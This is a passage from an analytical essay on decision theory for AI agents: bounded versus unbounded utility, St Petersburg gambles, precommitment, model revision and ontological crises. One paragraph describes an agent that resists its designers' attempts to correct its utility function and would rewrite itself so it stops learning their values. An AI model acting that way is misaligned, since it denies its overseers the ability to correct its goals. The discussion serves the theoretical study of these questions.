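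Utility is bounded in the model. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent also starts with an optimal policy and knows exactly what each modification would do. A real agent falls short of this, so it may have good reasons to modify itself, such as finding a faster way to make the same choices.

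Another assumption is that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes cases like Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if he can tell that they will pay him $100 once in town. An agent that decides afresh in town will see no reason to pay, so the driver leaves it behind. It would gain by rewriting itself to keep such promises, even with bounded utility.

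If probability is only finitely additive, bounded utility also isn't enough to remove an agent's reasons to change its own rule. The agent with the mixed lottery would accept a loss to avoid learning which ticket won, so it would gain, by its present preferences, from rewriting itself to ignore the result. Countable additivity removes this reason to change the rule.

### Why self-endorsement proves little

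An agent that maximises paper clips would endorse its framework just as firmly as one that cares about people. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's initial utility function, and they acknowledge that safety against self-modification helps little if that function is bad. An agent of the third kind will resist its designers' attempts to correct the function. If the designers wanted the function to change as the agent learned more about their values, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

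Two agents can also endorse incompatible bounds. Suppose agent A has utility N/(N + 10¹⁰) for saving N lives and agent B has N/(N + 10²⁰). Each expects to choose between saving 10⁹ lives for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10¹⁵.

| | Certain 10⁹ lives | 1 in 1,000 chance of 10¹⁵ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility for A | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Expected utility for B | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ |

If A adopted B's function, it would take the gamble, which A now considers about 90 times worse than the certain option. If B adopted A's function, it would take the certain option, which B now considers 1,000 times worse than the gamble. So each agent refuses to adopt the other's function, and neither refusal is evidence about which bound is right.

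### When every framework has an infinite score

Everitt and colleagues don't consider unbounded utility, but their argument would fail if a policy's total expected utility were infinite. A policy that chooses a worse action after one observation might still have an infinite total, so the agent could adopt it without lowering its expected utility.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of lives it saves, and it is considering adopting A's bounded function. It expects to save about a million lives in ordinary situations under either function. But there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it will someday have to choose between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes are lives saved. It would take the gamble under its current function, but under A's function it would value the gamble at about 33 lives and save the 1,000 instead.

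The agent should refuse to bound its utility function if it judges by its current one, because keeping that function has infinite expected utility and bounding it has finite expected utility. But if there is also a remote chance that the agent will save a number of lives drawn from a St Petersburg distribution, whichever function it has, both options have infinite expected utility and the comparison no longer favours either. If it might also cause deaths on the same scale, both expected utilities are undefined. The agent's verdict on its own framework therefore depends on which remote possibilities it includes.

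Goodsell's theory can do better, because it lets the agent ignore a possibility that is equally likely under both functions. The one-in-a-billion chance of choosing the gamble then again determines the choice of function, even if bounding would save an extra billion lives in ordinary situations. An agent that defends its framework this way won't persuade someone who already doubts that tiny probabilities should dominate every decision.

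### Restricting, leaving unranked, or binding

The agent might instead keep its linear values and rank only integrable gambles. This doesn't change its preferences among those gambles, but the agent may be unable to evaluate the decision to adopt the restriction. A countable mixture of integrable gambles may not be integrable, so the agent might be able to rank its options in each emergency it could face, but not its policies for responding to all of them.

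Christiano raised a similar difficulty for someone who considers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Such a person might face infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. But their parents' choices about how to raise them affected what they would do in all of those decisions, so the parents faced infinitely many outcomes. Designers face the same problem when they choose an agent's framework.

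An agent that considers every gamble but accepts that it can't rank some pairs needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose it compares gambles by relative expectation and owns a St Petersburg gamble plus one extra life. It can't rank this against a St Petersburg gamble on a different coin, so it may agree to swap. It also can't rank the second gamble against the first gamble alone, so it may swap again. It has now lost one life in every state, although it never chose an option it considered worse than the one it had. It could prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, which would change its rule for acting but not its preferences.

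An agent that binds itself in advance also revises only the rule. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, an online post, compares this to Parfit's hitchhiker and to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller sum behind. In each case, an agent can do better by committing to a rule it will later want to break. The post concludes that a decision theory shouldn't be rejected just because it requires such commitments. It still favours bounded utility, because commitments are messy and risky, and it is unclear whether they solve the problem in general.

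A simple example suggests that an agent can do worse by deciding afresh than by binding itself in advance. Suppose the agent owns a St Petersburg gamble whose outcomes are numbers of lives saved. After learning the result, it can swap that result for a fresh gamble by giving up 100 lives. An agent that decides afresh will always swap, because every result is finite and the fresh gamble's expected value is infinite. If it had bound itself never to swap, it would have had the same chances without losing the 100 lives.

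Some plans are better than never swapping. The agent could swap a result of 2 lives and keep anything larger. This plan differs from never swapping only if the result is 2, in which case it replaces 2 lives with something worth more than any finite number. By the sure-thing principle, it is better. Swapping results of 2 or 4 is better still. Each time the agent raises the largest result it will swap, the plan improves, yet raising this limit forever produces the plan of always swapping, which is worse than never swapping.

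There is no best threshold, so the agent has to pick one. If it keeps only results of at least a million lives, it will swap, and so give up the 100 lives, in all but about one in 524,000 cases. The parallel with the hitchhiker is also imperfect. The hitchhiker needs a commitment because the driver responds to it, but here nobody else is involved.

For an agent that is confident in its linear values, the smallest revision seems to be leaving some pairs of gambles unranked, provided it also refuses any option worse than one it has already given up. Bounding its utility function would make it abandon comparisons it was confident about. An agent that was never confident about gambles with astronomical stakes would give up much less by bounding.

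### Which failures should count?

By the commenter's standard, designers should decide which failures they want to avoid and accept whatever description results. The commenter counts intransitive preferences and violations of the sure-thing principle as problems, but not the lack of a utility function in itself. The commenter added that if designers chose probability and utility only because these make things nice, they should bound utility to make things nicer.

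In a related discussion, a critic asked what standard makes a violation of the axioms a failure. The critic argued that the agent's preferences can't be the standard, because they are what we are evaluating, and that it is unclear why the agent should accept any other. The agent might also prefer to be consistent, but it would have to weigh that preference against its others. Another participant replied that consistency has large benefits, since it lets designers prove things about an AI, and that it demands little, since it requires only an ordering of possible worlds and the designers can put any acceptable world at the top. The critic worried that people looking for consistent values "close" to their own would judge closeness by what was easy to program, and that an AI optimising these substitute values would move further and further from the original ones.

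An agent can judge a framework by its own preferences, without an outside standard, even though the critic is right that an axiom doesn't justify itself. If the agent cares about lives, it has reason to object to losing one in every possible state. It may have no view about which of two St Petersburg gambles on different coins is better, so it need not object to leaving them unranked. Sure losses therefore seem a better reason for revision than incompleteness. The same standard also counts against bounding utility if the agent is confident that it should take a gamble that saves 1,000 times as many lives on average.

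Christiano thought that unbounded utility probably leads to abandoning probability as the basis of decisions. His proofs showed that unbounded utility can conflict even with Weak Dominance. He argued that someone who rejects that principle still talks about probability distributions but isn't really using them to decide. Since the world contains no fundamental lotteries, one could instead start from preferences about uncertain situations and build different machinery to analyse them. He didn't say what that machinery would be, and overall he found bounded utility much more attractive.

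Goodsell's consistency proof suggests that the agent can give up the Countable Sure Thing Principle instead of probability. Giving up probability, by contrast, struck one reader as close to nihilism about decisions under uncertainty.

Others hold that mathematical convenience is no reason to change one's preferences. Yudkowsky replied to McGee's Dutch book that he loves life without limit and that his utility function is not up for grabs. Someone else who used the same slogan compared bounding one's utility to facing Newcomb's problem by turning oneself into a paper clip maximiser, then choosing whichever box leads to more paper clips. This makes the decision easy, but it replaces the original problem with a different one. The objection is strong if the agent's preferences are already settled, but it doesn't apply to changing how the agent acts on them or to filling gaps in them.

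### Revising the model and keeping the rule

Some work on revision examines how an agent should change its model of the world while keeping its decision rule. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, starts from the fact that no practical model includes everything that might happen. A decision tree is a diagram of possible choices and events, and Hammond calls it *enlivened* when it grows to include possibilities the agent had left out.

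His first example is Odysseus. A naive sailor thinks he can pass near the Sirens' island and get home early, or make a detour and get home late. Circe tells Odysseus that sailors who go near stay and die. She then adds the option of blocking everyone's ears with wax, and finally that of leaving his own ears open and having his crew tie him to the mast. Odysseus's list of possibilities is getting longer, which is different from learning which possibility on a fixed list is true. He can't consider having himself tied up until that option is on the list.

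An agent can allow for this before it knows what is missing. If η is the probability that something outside the model will happen after a move, Hammond values the move at

(1 − η) × (value of the modelled future) + η × (estimated value of the unmodelled one).

Suppose getting home early is worth 10 and getting home late is worth 8. A sailor who has never heard of the Sirens might still assign a 5% chance to some unknown danger near the island and estimate its value at −40. The short route past the island is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, which is less than 8, so he should take the detour. Chess programs use estimates in a similar way when they can't follow a position to the end of the game.

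Hammond argues that the usual justification of expected utility still works for finite decision trees with estimated values. He recommends building the best model one can, choosing the option with the highest estimated value, and being ready to revise the model before the next decision. When the agent adds new possibilities, its probabilities given that none of them occurs should match its old ones. For example, if it gave two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and now reserves 0.1 for something new, those probabilities become 0.54 and 0.36.

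Hammond concedes that a fuller account of rationality would require justifying the estimates. These must also be real numbers. But if an agent with unbounded utility thinks the unmodelled future might include a St Petersburg gamble, no finite estimate is high enough, and an infinite one makes every move with a positive η infinitely valuable. Hammond's procedure can therefore help an agent revise its model, but not decide whether to bound its utility.

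A new model may also leave the agent unsure what its goal means. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, designers might give an agent a goal about the movement of atoms, and the agent might adopt a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects. It would have to translate its goal into the new model's terms before it could make plans.

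De Blanc proposes matching each state in an agent's new model with a probability distribution over states in its old one. A computer searches for the match that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then discovers that the corridor has five. The best match links the two right ends and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large ones.

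De Blanc's method gives each new state an average of the old states' utilities, so no new state can be better than the best old one. De Blanc doesn't discuss this consequence. Suppose an agent values lives linearly, but its old model allows at most 10 billion people. If it discovers that there could be 10²⁰, the translated utility function still can't exceed the value of 10 billion lives, a bound that nobody chose. The agent could extend the linear function instead, but nothing in the old model gives it a reason to. The agent can't use the new model to determine whether its values were linear or only looked linear up to 10 billion, because that is a question about its preferences.

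### Real machines are finite

One could object that none of this matters to a machine with finite memory in a finite world. One reader of Christiano's proofs pointed out that if there is a maximum density of data, only finitely many outcomes can fit into the part of space and time an agent can affect. An agent that makes only finitely many choices also can't complete McGee's infinite series of bets. Li considers it an open question whether the set of states that matters to us is effectively infinite.

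A machine's limits aren't always fixed. *utility functions without a maximum*, an online discussion, describes an AI that has to output the largest number it can. With n bits of memory, a program can run for at most about 2ⁿ steps before it halts or repeats itself, so the AI can't calculate forever and still produce an answer. But if it can build more memory, it will, and each extra bit doubles the limit. The world may also be larger than the agent's physical theory allows. In a discussion of *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, one reader objected that Savage's theory requires preferences about physically impossible acts. The reply was that "impossible" usually means very improbable, since we could be wrong about physics.

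A finite machine can reason about infinitely many outcomes without listing them. A short program can represent a repair with no maximum wait and calculate the average wait. It can represent the St Petersburg gamble just as easily and prove that the gamble's expected utility is infinite.

The machine could ignore any prize too large for it to store, but its choices would then depend on its number format. The largest power of 2 that fits in an ordinary 64-bit whole number is 2⁶³, so a machine using this format would value the gamble at 63 lives. The largest that fits in the standard 64-bit format for decimals is 2¹⁰²³, so a machine using that format would value the gamble at 1,023 lives. Offered 500 lives for certain instead, the first machine would take them and the second would take the gamble, although both were supposed to value lives equally.

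McGee granted that we make only finitely many choices, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on this. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* finds this answer more poetic than satisfying, and it is a weak reason to worry about an infinite series of bets that no one can offer. The case for taking infinite gambles seriously is stronger when they come from an agent's own uncertainty, such as uncertainty about population size. There the agent makes a single choice using a model with infinitely many possibilities.
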